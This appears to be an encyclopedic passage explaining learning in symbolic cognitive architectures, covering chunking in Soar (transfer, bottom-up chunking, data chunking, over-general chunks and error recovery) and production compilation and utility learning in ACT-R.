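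Soar learned all 61 chunks from three problems, although Laird and colleagues chose the problems carefully. Chunks also helped within a single problem, when a pattern from one part of the solution came up again later. Steier and colleagues report that this halved the number of decisions in some runs of the Eight Puzzle. The same chunks also apply to goals that have the blank in the centre but the tiles in a different order, because they compare a tile's current position with its goal position and ignore its number. For goals with the blank elsewhere, Soar can first solve the puzzle with the blank in the centre and then move the blank to its final cell, which takes two more chunks.

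Other tasks showed less transfer. Steier and colleagues summarize results from R1-Soar, which did about a quarter of the work of an expert system for configuring VAX computers. Chunking reduced the number of decisions within one problem by a factor of 3.6 when Soar had no search-control rules to begin with, and by 1.7 when it had a full set. When the same problem was repeated, the factor was between 20 and 200, but chunks learned on one problem had little effect on different ones. In a program that designed sorting algorithms, learning to design one algorithm reduced the decisions needed for another by at most 20%. The Eight Puzzle favours transfer because it has many symmetries. All these figures count decisions rather than time, and a decision can take longer when there are more rules to match.

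### Bottom-up chunking and the power law of practice

In the example, Soar had three substates open at once. If it builds chunks at every level, a second attempt at the same problem needs no search. It can also chunk from the bottom up, building a chunk only for a substate with no substate below it. On the next attempt, that chunk prevents the lowest impasse, so the substate above becomes the lowest and can produce a chunk. Both methods eventually produce the same results, but bottom-up chunking takes more practice and begins with the reasoning that recurs most often.

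The bottom-up method is the older one and comes from psychology. George Miller used the word "chunk" in 1956 for a symbol that stands for a pattern of other symbols. This helped to explain why people can keep roughly the same number of items in mind whether the items are simple or complex. In 1981, Newell and Rosenbloom used the idea to explain how people speed up with practice. On many tasks, the time *T* for one trial follows a power law,

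$$T = B\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where *N* is the number of trials so far, *B* is the time for the first trial and α is a positive constant. If α is 0.3, every doubling of practice cuts the time by about 19%. Going from the first trial to the second therefore helps as much, in proportion, as going from the 1,000th to the 2,000th.

Newell and Rosenbloom proposed that people steadily learn chunks for the patterns they meet, and that larger patterns recur less often. In one task they considered, from an experiment by Robert Seibel, some of ten lights go on and the subject presses the matching buttons as fast as possible. Any two given lights are on together in about a quarter of the 1,023 possible patterns, so a chunk for that pair soon proves useful. A chunk for all ten lights helps with only one pattern. Improvement is therefore fast at first and slows with practice.

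Rosenbloom built a computer model of this account, and a similar mechanism was added to Soar in early 1984. Steier and colleagues later reproduced the power law for Seibel's task in Soar. They had to assume that human reaction time corresponds to the number of decision cycles, and they used bottom-up chunking. With chunks at every level, Soar, unlike people, would have needed no further practice on a pattern after seeing it once.

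### Chunking as explanation-based generalization

Rosenbloom and Laird showed that the four inputs of explanation-based generalization have counterparts in Soar. The domain theory is the problem space in which Soar reasons, and the training example is the situation at the impasse. The goal concept is the kind of result that would resolve the impasse, such as a preference for one operator. The operationality criterion is that a term must describe something already in working memory before the impasse. The record of the rules that fired takes the place of the proof.

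The two methods differ in when they generalize. Mitchell and colleagues regress a general goal through the proof, so the rules of the theory determine where the variables go. Soar traces the conditions through the particular objects of the example and puts in variables afterwards. This is simpler, but Soar has to guess from a single example which objects must be the same. In practice the difference was often small, and Soar learned almost the same concepts as Mitchell and colleagues' method on several of their examples.

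### One mechanism for all learning

Other researchers expected a general learner to need several methods. ACT*, John Anderson's architecture of the early 1980s, had six. Laird and colleagues held that a general mechanism should improve performance on every task the system can attempt, learn from any source of knowledge, improve every part of the system, and produce results that transfer to new situations.

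Their case for chunking rests on the design of Soar. Soar stored all its long-term knowledge as rules, which are what chunking produces. Any gap in those rules leads to an impasse, and Soar can reason about any impasse and learn from the result. If so, different kinds of reasoning can produce different kinds of learning, and Soar needs no other learning mechanism. Steier and colleagues recall that the group adopted this hypothesis "at first tentatively, but then with increasing commitment".

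Examples of chunking in Soar vary widely. In one, a person advised Soar on how to solve an algebraic equation. Soar checked the advice before using it, and the chunks from this check stored what it had learned. In another, Soar read a description of the Eight Puzzle in simplified English. At first, it followed the description step by step, and the resulting chunks were nearly identical to rules a programmer would have written.

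These examples show that chunking is versatile, but Steier and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tried to test the hypothesis definitively. Soar had not yet learned in systems of more than about a thousand rules, adapted the solution of one problem to a merely similar one, or devised a completely new way to represent a task. A designer had also written the reasoning behind each kind of learning, so part of the work of building a learning method had moved from designing the architecture to writing its rules.

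### Storing a new fact

Learning facts was a more basic test, because a system cannot derive an arbitrary fact from what it already knows. Suppose Soar sees the meaningless string "gaf" and has to recall it later. *Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar* (Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird, 1989) explains why this is difficult.

Soar can easily learn to recognize the string "gaf". It examines the string in a substate and returns a note that the string has occurred. The resulting chunk has "gaf" in its conditions and the note in its actions, so it fires when the string appears again. To recall the string, Soar needs a chunk that has "gaf" in its actions but not in its conditions. If Soar copies the string in a substate, the copying tests the string, so "gaf" becomes a condition and the chunk can recall it only when it is already present. Rosenbloom and colleagues call this the data chunking problem.

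Their solution is to build the string from parts Soar can already produce. They gave it rules for producing the 26 letters, from which it can assemble any of the 17,576 three-letter strings. The string Soar has seen affects only the order in which it tries these strings, through preferences for "g", then "a", then "f". Chunking ignores such preferences when it collects conditions, on the grounds that they change how quickly Soar finds a result but not whether it is correct.

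Soar also needs a test for when to stop assembling the string. Comparing the new string with the original would put the original back into the new chunk's conditions, so Soar uses its recognition chunk instead. It stops when it has assembled a string that it recognizes but cannot yet recall. This might occasionally be a different string it has seen, in which case it can try again. The final chunk produces "gaf" without requiring the string to be present.

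In Dietterich's terms, this is new knowledge. Soar could have assembled any of the strings beforehand, but nothing in its rules implied that it would see this one. The method works because the chunk's conditions leave out what led Soar to choose "gaf". But a chunk with no conditions fires in every situation, so if Soar stored many facts this way, they would all enter working memory at once. Rosenbloom and colleagues therefore had Soar also learn cues, so that a partial description retrieves one object and the facts about it. They conceded that they would probably not have designed a memory for past events this way if they had started from scratch.

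### Induction by chunking

A year later, Rosenbloom and Aasman's *Knowledge Level and Inductive Uses of Chunking (EBL)* extended the method to generalizing from several examples by letting the theory contain statements that the system does not yet believe. Suppose a system believes that dolphins are fish, but can also construct the explanation that dolphins are mammals and mammals are warm-blooded. If someone tells it that Fred, a dolphin, is warm-blooded, it has a reason to accept that explanation. Unlike in ordinary explanation-based generalization, the example supplies part of the justification, so a partial evaluator would need it.

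In the main demonstration, Soar learns which objects count as "good". The correct answer is anything mobile, whatever its shape or size. The first good example is a large, wheeled square. Soar stores its properties together with more general ones: wheeled, mobile or any mobility; square, regular, polygon or any shape; large or any size. The second good example is large, tracked and elliptical. Soar compares the two and learns four chunks that reject "wheeled", "square", "regular" and "polygon". The third example is a large, stationary rectangle that is not good. It differs from the remaining description only in mobility, so Soar rejects "any mobility" and keeps "mobile". Soar still cannot determine whether size matters, because all three examples were large and it would need to see a small good object to settle that.

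In this case, the rules for comparing examples generalize, and chunking only stores the result. Rosenbloom and Aasman had hoped that chunking would contribute more. If Soar can explain why an object is good, it learns a chunk whose conditions describe such objects in general terms. But Soar can only run its rules and cannot read them, so it cannot retrieve that description and compare it with the next example. To use explanations in induction, Rosenbloom and Aasman had to write a second set of rules as data and program Soar to reason with them step by step.

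They considered changing the architecture but were reluctant, partly because the restriction fitted what psychologists knew about automatic skills in people. They suggested instead that chunking and explanation-based learning might be separate abilities, a considerable retreat from the idea that one mechanism covers both. Chunking would store every result automatically, while explanation would be something a system does deliberately and can inspect.

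### Soar's other learning mechanisms

Soar's developers later changed the architecture, and the version Laird describes has separate memories for facts and for past events. The memory for events saves a snapshot of the current situation after every decision, so Soar no longer has to reconstruct what it has seen to remember it. Soar can retrieve either kind of memory from a partial description. For example, it can find the same trash can by its colour, brand or size, whereas a chunk fires only when all its conditions match. Soar has no automatic mechanism for learning facts, so it has to store them deliberately.

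Laird also describes reinforcement learning, which adjusts numerical preferences according to the rewards that follow an action. Chunking cannot correct a preference using later experience, because it records only what the reasoning concluded at the time. But a chunk can store a first estimate of an operator's value, which reinforcement learning then adjusts. However, chunking requires the same reasoning to give the same result every time, so Soar does not use it when numerical preferences decided a choice within the substate.

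These additions count against the claim that, in practice, chunking suffices for all learning. The work on "gaf" had shown that chunking could store facts, but a separate memory does so with far less effort. Chunking remains Soar's way of turning deliberation into rules, including deliberation that draws on the newer memories. According to *04 ProceduralKnowledgeLearning* in Soar's manual, chunking is a core capability of the architecture, but users now have to switch it on.

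## When a chunk differs from the reasoning it replaces

Soar finds a chunk's conditions by tracing back through its reasoning. If the trace misses something that mattered, the chunk can give an answer that the reasoning would not have given. *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, the Soar manual's chapter on chunking, defines a chunk as correct if, when it matches but is stopped from firing, Soar would reach an impasse, repeat the reasoning from which it learned the chunk, and get exactly the same results. This is stricter than the standard for symbol-level learning, which allows a rule to give any answer that the deliberation could have given.

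An over-general chunk fails the test because it fires where the original reasoning would never have taken place. A chunk can also fire in the right situations and still give the wrong results. Suppose an agent looks after a building. In a substate, it notes that at least one window is open, and it creates an alert because of that note. If three windows are open, the agent makes only one note and creates one alert. But the chunk skips the note and tests for an open window directly, so it matches three times and creates three alerts.

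An over-specific chunk is correct whenever it fires, but it misses situations that the same reasoning would have covered. Soar then has to reason again and learn another chunk, which takes extra time but does not produce a wrong answer.

A chunk that gives the same results as the reasoning it replaces can still change how an agent behaves. In *A preliminary analysis of the Soar architecture*, Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues (1989) described an agent that subtracted numbers column by column. Once it had learned chunks for the columns, it wrote all the digits and borrowing marks at the same time, which no person could do. They dealt with this by turning off chunking wherever the agent acted on its surroundings.

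The test also compares a chunk only with Soar's own reasoning. If Soar's rules describe the world incorrectly, a chunk that reproduces the error still passes.

### From 1,263 rules to 8

Older versions of Soar tended to learn over-specific chunks. Like the 1986 algorithm, Soar 9.4 worked from the values it found in working memory and turned only identifiers into variables, so numbers stayed as they were. Soar 9.6 introduced an algorithm called explanation-based behavior summarization. Soar's manual compares the two versions on a more recent subtraction agent, which learned 1,263 rules under Soar 9.4 and 8 under Soar 9.6.

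The manual prints one rule of each kind. Both apply to the units column of a problem such as 500 − 137. Since 0 is less than 7, the agent has to borrow, but the tens column also has a 0 on top, so it borrows from the hundreds. The 5 becomes 4, the 0 in the tens column becomes 10 and then 9, and the answer for the units column is 10 − 7 = 3. These are the central parts of the two rules:

| What this part of the rule refers to | Soar 9.4 | Soar 9.6 |
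|---|---|---|
| Top digit of the current column | `^digit1 0` | `^digit1 { <d2> < <d1> }` |
| Bottom digit of the current column | `^digit2 7` | `^digit2 <d1>` |
| Top digit of the next column | `^digit1 0` | `^digit1 { <d3> < <o3> }` |
| Top digit of the column after that | `^digit1 5` | `^digit1 { <d4> >= <o2> }` |
| Digit to write as the answer | `^result 3` | `^result <r1>` |

Names in angle brackets are variables, and braces enclose the tests a value must pass. The variables `<o2>` and `<o3>` both stand for the number 1, which the agent keeps in working memory.

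The first rule does not apply to 600 − 137, because it requires a 5 in the hundreds column. The second requires only that the top digit is smaller than the bottom one, that the next top digit is less than 1, and that the one after that is at least 1. Its other conditions look up sums and differences in the agent's tables, so that `<r1>` is the right answer for the given digits. The second rule covers 405 combinations, because the top digit is smaller in 45 pairs of digits and there are nine possible digits to borrow from. Soar 9.4 would have needed a separate rule for each combination.

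### How the new algorithm generalizes

The new algorithm can produce such rules because it records more about the reasoning. Whenever a rule fires in a substate, Soar still stores the values that matched, but it now also stores the rule's variables and any constraints on them. The behavior trace consists of the stored rule firings that led to a result and the connections between them.

Suppose a robot is deciding whether to lift a parcel that weighs 3 kilograms, and two rules fire in the substate:

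1. If parcel *p* has weight *w*, and *w* is less than 7, note that *p* is light.
2. If there is a note that *q* is light, and the arm is free, recommend lifting *q*.

The recommendation is the result, so Soar works backwards from the second rule, a process called backtracing. The arm was free before the substate opened, so "the arm is free" becomes a condition of the chunk. The note exists only inside the substate, so Soar traces back to the rule that created it. The parcel and its weight existed before the substate opened, so they become conditions too.

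Soar then groups all the variables that refer to the same object into a set called an identity. Here *p* and *q* share an identity because the first rule created the note that the second rule tested. Soar attaches the constraint "less than 7" to the identity of *w*. The resulting chunk recommends lifting any parcel that weighs less than 7 kilograms when the arm is free. Soar 9.4 would have learned to lift only parcels that weigh exactly 3 kilograms.

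Two variables share an identity only if the reasoning connects them. Having the same name in different rules or matching the same value is not enough. STRIPS used a similar principle to decide which variables to merge, but Soar's 1986 algorithm did not.

Sometimes the reasoning requires a particular value. If the first rule had copied the parcel's colour into the note, and the second rule had accepted only red parcels, the chunk would have to require a red parcel, so Soar would turn the variable for the colour back into a constant.

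This care can leave a chunk with more conditions than it needs. The subtraction rule tests for the number 1 twice, as `<o2>` and `<o3>`, because two steps of the reasoning used it for different purposes. Soar has no guarantee that both steps would always find the same element, even though this agent stores only one such number. If a designer declares that there is never more than one element of a certain kind, Soar merges the conditions.

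Arithmetic can still make a chunk over-specific. Suppose one rule in the substate adds two numbers, and another accepts the total only if it is less than 5. A Soar rule cannot do addition in its conditions, so the chunk cannot test whether two numbers add up to less than 5. Soar therefore puts the original numbers in the chunk's conditions. If they were 1 and 2, the chunk applies only to 1 and 2, although the reasoning would also have worked for 1 and 3.

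According to Laird, the new design ensures that a chunk agrees with the substate's reasoning and applies as widely as that reasoning allows, but no further. The manual, however, describes several ways in which Soar can still learn an over-general or otherwise incorrect rule, though it says over-specific rules may no longer be a common problem.

### How chunks go wrong

One cause is reasoning that depends on something being absent from the substate. Suppose a robot is looking for a shelf to fetch a cup from. One rule marks a shelf as blocked in the substate if something stands in front of it. Another recommends a shelf that holds a cup and isn't marked as blocked. When Soar learns a chunk from a clear shelf, it has no practical way to work out why the mark is absent, so it leaves that test out. The chunk then recommends any shelf that holds a cup, including blocked ones.

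Schrödl extended his proofs to handle a similar problem in chess, but in Soar the designer has to deal with it. If the second rule directly tested that nothing stands in front of the shelf, the chunk would include that test, because the test concerns facts that existed before the substate opened.

A chunk can also leave out the reasons for choosing one operator over another. Soar's designers originally assumed that the rules proposing operators and testing for success would contain everything needed for a correct result, so chunks could leave out preferences. But a robot might have to choose a container for hot soup. Its rules propose every container in the kitchen, and another rule prefers heatproof ones. The test for success checks only that the robot has chosen a container. The robot always chooses a heatproof one when it deliberates, but its chunk may recommend a plastic tub because it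 doesn't include the preference.

In another example from the manual, an operator has a "worst" preference so that Soar uses it only after trying everything else. If calling a technician is the last resort, a chunk may recommend it immediately.

Soar has a setting that also traces back through the relevant preferences and adds their reasons to the chunk's conditions. This makes chunks more specific and takes extra time. It would also interfere with the method for storing the string "gaf", which worked only because chunking ignored preferences. Whether leaving out preferences is a mistake therefore depends on what the designer uses them for. Soar always traces preferences that require or prohibit an operator, because these directly determine which operators are allowed.

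Random choices cause trouble for a different reason. If a robot has no reason to prefer either of two corridors and picks the left one at random, a chunk would make that choice a permanent rule. Reasoning again might have led to the right-hand corridor, so the chunk fails the test. According to the manual, Soar marks operators that it chose at random or by numerical preferences, and discards any chunk that depends on them. Laird reports plans to allow such chunks once the agent has enough experience to make them very likely to be correct.

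Problems also arise when a result depends on having tried everything. Suppose an agent wants to know whether a key is in a desk. In a substate, it examines every drawer, finds nothing, and has no operators left. This produces another impasse, which signals that the search is over, and a rule then concludes that the desk does not contain the key. That rule tests only for the impasse, not for anything that existed beforehand, so the chunk would have no conditions and Soar rejects it. But the conclusion remains available, and if the agent uses it in further reasoning, Soar can learn another chunk that has no conditions about the drawers.

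To prevent this, a designer can use what the manual calls "a bit of a hack" and have the rule test for a special mark that Soar adds to such substates. If Soar finds this test while tracing back, it builds no chunk from the conclusion or from anything the agent later derives from it.

### Recalled facts that change

Chunks can also go out of date. Suppose an office robot recalls from its memory for facts that the printer is in room 12, and works out that it should go there to collect a document. If it recalled the fact directly into the substate, Soar treats the fact as part of the reasoning and does not make it a condition of the chunk. The chunk then sends the robot to room 12 whenever it has to collect a document. If someone moves the printer to room 15, the robot may update the stored fact, but the chunk still fires and prevents the impasse that would have led the robot to look up the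 new location.

A similar error can occur even if the stored facts stay the same. Soar retrieves memories partly by how recently and how often it has used them, so the same request might later retrieve a different fact. Chunking has no access to the reasons for the retrieval.

A designer can have the agent recall the fact before the substate opens, so that the fact becomes a condition of the chunk. The chunk will then not fire on an outdated fact, but it is useful only if the agent recalls the fact each time. This would be a serious drawback for an agent that learns from instructions, because it should be able to do a task without looking up the instructions again. For such agents, the manual recommends recalling the instructions into the substate so that they do not become conditions. The rules that use the instructions must also test the corresponding features of the current situation.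 If the instruction is to put red blocks in the bin, a rule should check that the block in front of the robot is red. Otherwise the chunk may make the robot put every block in the bin.

### Safeguards and defaults

Many of these errors are easier to detect than to repair. According to the manual, Soar could detect nearly all of the known problems in the reasoning behind a chunk and avoid building the chunk. However, Soar 9.6.0 has only one such filter that users can switch on, for reasoning from absence in the substate. It is off by default, partly because the missing test is often harmless. Some agents reason from absence so often that they would learn nothing with the filter on.

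The reference page for Soar's *chunk* command, which controls learning, lists further filters for missing preferences, recalled facts, uncertain choices and notes with several causes, but describes them all as not yet working. The treatment of random choices is therefore unclear. The page lists them among the situations that Soar currently allows, but according to the manual's chapter, Soar discards chunks based on them. The documentation is also inconsistent about the setting that adds the reasons for preferences. The page's table of settings shows it as on, but the text below the table and the manual's chapter both give its default as off.

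Chunking is off by default. Designers can switch it on everywhere or only in certain substates, and Soar can count how many chunks involved reasoning from absence or recalled facts. The reference page also describes a command, not yet implemented, that would nearly automate the manual's test. When a chunk matched, Soar would hold it back, let the impasse occur and check whether the same chunk formed again. It would also measure how much time the chunk saves.

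Switching off chunking only partly removes the problem, because Soar still has to decide how long each result of a substate should last. To do so, it builds a temporary rule, called a justification, that records what the result depended on. Soar removes a justification as soon as its conditions stop holding. Justifications can be over-general for some of the same reasons as chunks, so a result may remain in working memory after something it depended on is no longer true.

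### Correcting a decision without changing the rule

In an abstract for a January 1988 seminar, published in AIList Digest's *AIList V6 #4* (1988), Laird listed the assumptions that made it difficult for Soar to recover from a wrong chunk. Soar could add rules but never forget, modify or replace them, and neither its learning mechanism nor its problem solver could examine them. He called it a "radical hypothesis", especially given this difficulty, that chunking was sufficient for all cognitive learning.

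People can inspect chunks with Soar's tools, but a Soar agent cannot inspect them as part of its reasoning. This is because, as Rosenbloom and colleagues explain, firing a rule puts the contents of its actions into working memory, but not the rule itself. For example, if a rule makes a robot stop at a red light, "stop" appears in working memory without a statement that red lights are the reason.

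Laird (1988), in *Recovery from Incorrect Knowledge in Soar*, proposed correcting the agent's decisions without changing its old rules. The agent reconsiders a decision that may have been wrong and learns a new chunk that leads to a better decision next time. This uses Soar's existing impasses and chunking, so the architecture doesn't have to change.

Laird, Yager and colleagues, in *Learning in Tele-autonomous Systems using Soar*, applied the method to a robot arm that had to line up small blocks viewed by an overhead camera. The robot first practised on cubes, with a person advising it on which moves to consider. One chunk it learned rated "approach" as the best operator when the empty gripper was above a block that had to be moved.

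They then gave it blocks in the shape of triangular prisms. From above, a prism looked like a cube with a line down the middle. The gripper had to close on the two vertical faces to lift it, because it slipped off the sloping ones. The robot's internal model had been written for cubes and left out the gripper's orientation, so the chunk agreed with the robot's reasoning but failed on the real prisms. Reasoning again would not have helped, because the model would still have predicted success. Without further guidance, the robot would have kept trying to pick up the block indefinitely.

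Recovery went as follows:

1. The robot moved its arm away and saw that the block was still on the table, so it knew that at least one of its decisions had been wrong.
2. It stopped trusting its stored preferences and forced an impasse at every decision. To do this, it proposed a dummy operator and rated it both better and worse than each of the others. The conflict kept the old chunk from settling the choice.
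3. In the substate, it reconsidered "approach". A person pointed out that the gripper was not aligned with the line on the block, and told the robot that approaching in this position would fail.
4. Soar learned a chunk that rates "rotate" as better than "approach" when the gripper is above a block but not aligned with its line.
5. The robot then evaluated "rotate", with the person's help, and selected it. The person signalled that the problem was solved, the robot stopped forcing impasses, and its old chunks completed the task.

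After this, the robot aligned its gripper before approaching a prism. The old chunk still rates "approach" as best, but the new one overrides it. According to Soar's manual, when Soar chooses an operator, it removes candidates that are worse than another before it considers which are "best".

This also explains why the person could not just point to the correct action. If the robot had learned only that "rotate" was good, the old chunk would still have recommended "approach". The person also had to identify the relevant features, because a new chunk based only on "approach" being bad would have been over-general too, and the robot would have avoided approaching any block.

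The method works only if the agent notices the error. A block left on the table is easy to see, but a chunk that leads to a slow route or a slightly worse choice may never give the agent a reason to reconsider. While the agent is forcing an impasse at every decision, it also loses the time that chunking had saved.

Finding the relevant features is also difficult. Laird and colleagues suggested that the robot could experiment on its own and guess which features matter, perhaps starting with those that a successful operator changes. They expected it to make many wrong guesses and learn further over-general chunks before it identified the right features.

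Laird's 1988 paper demonstrates recovery only from wrong control knowledge, which determines the choice of operators, and proposes extensions for other kinds. Control knowledge is easier to correct because one preference can override another. In the prism example, the new chunk changed the robot's choice but did not correct its model of what happens when the gripper closes. *Correcting and Extending Domain Knowledge Using Outside Guidance* (Laird et al., 1990) described a technique that could also correct and extend the domain theory, again using chunking and a robot arm.

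Because the old chunk remains, corrections have to cover every situation in which it is wrong. The robot's new chunk depends on seeing a line in the middle of the block. If a block needed careful alignment but had no such line, the old chunk would again make the robot approach, and the robot would need another correction.

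## Knowledge compilation in ACT and ACT-R

ACT-R descends from a series of theories that the psychologist John Anderson began publishing in the 1970s. He wanted to explain how people acquire skills, so he and his colleagues tested the theories against experiments on learners. ACT-R introduces its compiled rules gradually. A new rule has to compete with the rules that produced it, and ACT-R usually picks the older rules at first. A Soar chunk, by contrast, takes effect as soon as Soar learns it, so a wrong one can do damage immediately.

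ACT-R uses the words "chunk" and "utility" differently from work on chunking and the utility problem. In ACT-R, a chunk is a stored fact, such as 3 + 4 = 7, rather than a learned rule. *An Operational Semantics for the Cognitive Architecture ACT-R* (Gall and Frühwirth, 2017) describes it as a named structure with labelled slots, which can link it to other chunks. Utility is a number that ACT-R learns for each rule and uses to choose between rules that match. In the utility problem, it is the time a rule saves minus the time spent matching it.

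### From facts to rules

Anderson set out his account of skill in 1982 and 1983 and built it into his ACT* architecture. The account separates declarative knowledge (facts) from procedural knowledge (production rules). A beginner knows a new task only as facts, such as instructions and examples, and uses general rules to work out what they imply. This is slow, and it fails if the learner cannot recall a needed fact. With practice, the learner compiles the facts into rules for that task.

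*Skill Acquisition* (Anderson, 1985) illustrates this with a student, BR, learning the programming language LISP. She had to define a function, FIRST, that returns the first element of a list. LISP already has a function for this, CAR, so the exercise was about how to write a definition. BR had a template and one example, a function that converts Fahrenheit to centigrade, and she copied its structure piece by piece. The example had parentheses around an argument because that argument was itself a calculation, and BR wrongly put parentheses around hers too. More than half of the 38 students who did the exercise with a computer tutor made the same mistake.

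Anderson and his colleagues reproduced BR's main steps in a simulation that relied mostly on general rules for analogy. One of these rules looks for a solved problem similar to the current one and sets the goal of adapting its solution. After solving the problem, the simulation compiled two rules that are specific to LISP but don't refer to the example. One writes the opening of a definition for any function of one variable, and the other writes the variable's name where the function needs it.

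ACT* makes such rules by two processes. Proceduralization builds a fact into a rule, so the system no longer has to hold the fact in working memory. Suppose a learner has a general rule: if the goal is to create a structure and a known operation creates it, set the steps of that operation as subgoals. The learner also knows that the LISP function CONS inserts an element into a list. Proceduralization combines the two into a narrower rule: if the goal is to insert an element into a list, write CONS and set the subgoals of coding the element and the list.

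Composition merges rules that fire one after another. If the first rule has conditions $C_1$ and actions $A_1$, and the second has $C_2$ and $A_2$, the merged rule is

$$\text{IF } C_1 \wedge (C_2 - A_1)\ \text{ THEN }\ (A_1 - G(C_2)) \wedge A_2.$$

Here $C_2 - A_1$ contains the conditions of the second rule that the first rule's actions did not satisfy. This is the same calculation as regressing a goal through an action in a plan. $A_1 - G(C_2)$ contains the first rule's actions, except for any goals it set that the second rule achieved. For example, to insert the first element of one list into another, the first rule writes CONS and sets the goal of coding the element. The second rule achieves that goal by writing CAR. The merged rule writes both without setting the intermediate goal.

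Each successful use of a rule increases its strength, and stronger rules apply faster. ACT* also tuned its rules through generalization and discrimination. Generalization might turn separate rules for "kicks" and "hugs" into a rule that adds "s" to any verb. That rule gives the wrong form after a plural subject, so discrimination would then add a condition that the subject is singular.

By 1985 Anderson had come to doubt that people tune their rules automatically. In one experiment, people could restrict when they used a problem-solving step only if they could consciously state the restriction. People also generalized from a single example, as BR did, while ACT*'s mechanism needed several. He suggested that people generalize by ordinary problem solving, and that compilation stores the result. Five years later, Rosenbloom and Aasman reached a similar separation between problem solving and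 storing its result in Soar.

### Why ACT-R needed a different method

Anderson later abandoned this form of compilation. Taatgen and Lee (2003), in *Production Compilation*, write that he did so because there was little evidence for it and because the learned rules could send the system into an endless loop or make it stop too early.

Composition could also produce rules too powerful to be realistic. Taatgen and Lee describe three rules for adding three numbers. The first retrieves the sum of the first two numbers from memory, the second retrieves the sum of that result and the third number, and the last gives the answer. ACT* and Soar could merge these into one rule that adds any three numbers in a single step. People generally cannot do this even after long practice. Nor can they write all the digits of a subtraction at once, as one Soar agent did.

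The next version, in ACT-R, had the opposite problem, because a model could learn a rule from an example only after setting itself the goal of building a record of how the example worked. Taatgen (2000), in *Proceduralization in ACT-R*, objected that this implied people deliberately control which rules they acquire. He proposed that new rules should form automatically as a by-product of using old ones, and wrote a prototype. He and Anderson developed the idea into production compilation, which ACT-R still uses.

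### How two rules become one

Production compilation depends on a limit in ACT-R's design. Rules can test only the contents of a few buffers, each holding one fact at a time. One rule has to request a fact from long-term memory, and another has to use it once it arrives. Each rule, including a compiled one, can make at most one such request.

Suppose a model has two rules for addition:

- Rule A: if the goal is to add *a* and *b*, request the fact that gives their sum.
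- Rule B: if the goal is to add two numbers and memory has returned a fact with the sum *s*, answer *s*.

If the goal is to add 3 and 4, compilation works like this:

1. Rule A fires and requests the sum of 3 and 4.
2. Memory returns the fact 3 + 4 = 7, and Rule B fires and answers 7.
3. ACT-R takes the request out of Rule A and the test for the retrieved fact out of Rule B, since the new rule will need neither.
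4. It replaces the variables that the fact filled with the fact's own values, so *a* becomes 3, *b* becomes 4 and *s* becomes 7.
5. It joins what remains of the two rules. If the goal is to add 3 and 4, answer 7.

The fourth step is necessary because a rule that kept the variables could not determine *s*. It also makes the new rule narrower than the two rules it came from, which still handle all other sums. A rule takes about 50 milliseconds to fire, so if the retrieval takes 300 milliseconds, the original pair takes 400 and the new rule only 50.

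Longer sequences merge in stages. In Taatgen and Lee's example, a model adds 1, 2 and 3 with the three rules described above. The first two merge into a rule that, given 1, 2 and any third number, requests the sum of 3 and that number. This new rule can later merge with the last of the three to form a rule that answers 6 when the numbers are 1, 2 and 3. Most people add those three numbers often enough to acquire such a rule, but probably not 9, 3 and 4.

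A compiled rule is more widely useful when the retrieved fact is an instruction. Taatgen and Lee also modelled a simplified air traffic control game. The player must know that landing a plane begins with looking at an area called Hold Level 1, and that this area is at the bottom left of the screen. Three general rules retrieve the instruction, retrieve the location and move the eyes. Compilation combines them into one rule that moves the eyes to the bottom left whenever there is a plane to land. This rule is specific to the game, but it works for every plane.

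A compiled rule can be over-general. In the game, a DC-10 can use the short runway only in some weather. If a model remembers landing one there and its strategy is to repeat what worked before, it may compile the rule that DC-10s go on the short runway. Taatgen and Lee blame the strategy, not the compilation. That is fair, since the model would have made the same choice by recalling that landing. But the model might have recalled a different landing the next time, and the compiled rule removes that possibility.

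### Pairs that cannot be merged

According to Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, ACT-R merges two rules that fire in sequence only if the combined computation is deterministic, and compilation can remove retrievals from memory but not interactions with the environment. A rule that looks at a traffic light and a rule that acts on its colour therefore have to stay separate, because the light may be a different colour next time.

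Taatgen's prototype shows what this meant in an early implementation. It learned nothing from a pair in the following cases:

- Either rule retrieved more than one fact, or changed anything other than the current goal.
- The first rule started a subgoal, ended one or switched to another goal.
- The first rule ran ordinary program code or printed something.
- The rules tested for the absence of something in certain ways, especially with variables.

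The last restriction avoids some of the problems that reasoning from absence causes in Soar. The details depend on the version of ACT-R. In the prototype, rules retrieved facts as part of their conditions. By 2003 they had to request facts separately, and Anderson confirmed, in an answer collected in Ritter and Shiskowski's *ACT-R* (2003), that a retrieval in a rule's conditions prevented compilation.

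### How a new rule displaces its parents

When several rules match, ACT-R picks the one with the highest utility, with some random noise. The course page *Introduction to ACT R* gives the current formula for learning it. Whenever the model receives a reward *R*, every rule that fired recently has its utility *U* changed to

$$U + \alpha\,(R - \Delta t - U),$$

where Δ*t* is the time from the rule's use to the reward and α is the learning rate. A rule's utility therefore moves towards the reward minus the delay. If a correct answer earns a reward of 10, the utility of Rule A settles at 9.6, because the answer comes 0.4 seconds after it starts. The compiled rule for 3 + 4 would settle at 9.95.

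The compiled rule starts with a far lower utility. In the Python version of ACT-R, according to a note by terry (2009), a rule's utility starts at 0 by default, and the note's example sets α to 0.2. Laird explains that ACT-R raises the utility of the existing copy whenever the parents fire again and produce the same rule. If each repetition closes a fifth of the remaining gap to Rule A's utility, the new rule is about 1 below Rule A after ten repetitions and about 0.1 below after twenty. The noise then lets the new rule win some of the time. Each time it wins, it earns a reward with a shorter delay, until it usually beats Rule A for this sum.

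Earlier versions of ACT-R calculated a rule's value as *PG* − *C*, where *P* is the probability of reaching the goal, *G* is the goal's value and *C* is the time taken to reach it. Taatgen gave each new rule a penalty and some extra noise that faded with experience. In his example, the parent rule had a value of 10, and the new rule had a true value of 10.5 but started at 9. The new rule was chosen over its parent about 27% of the time at first and nearly always after 160 uses. If its true value was only 9.5, its chances of being chosen fell.

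Utility learning also gives some protection against rules that go out of date. If the compiled rule starts giving wrong answers and the model receives a reward of 0 for them, a single failure lowers the rule's utility from 9.95 to 7.95. Rule A then has the advantage again and can retrieve the corrected fact. A Soar chunk in the same position would keep firing until the agent noticed the error and learned something to override it. ACT-R's protection depends on the reward, however, so a rule that gives a slightly worse answer for the same reward will survive.

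A Soar chunk can replace all the reasoning in a substate, but ACT-R merges only two rules at a time, so it shortens long procedures gradually over many repetitions. This gradual learning suits ACT-R's purpose as a model of people. Laird reports that researchers who wanted Soar to match human learning closely had to modify it to use a chunk only after learning it several times.

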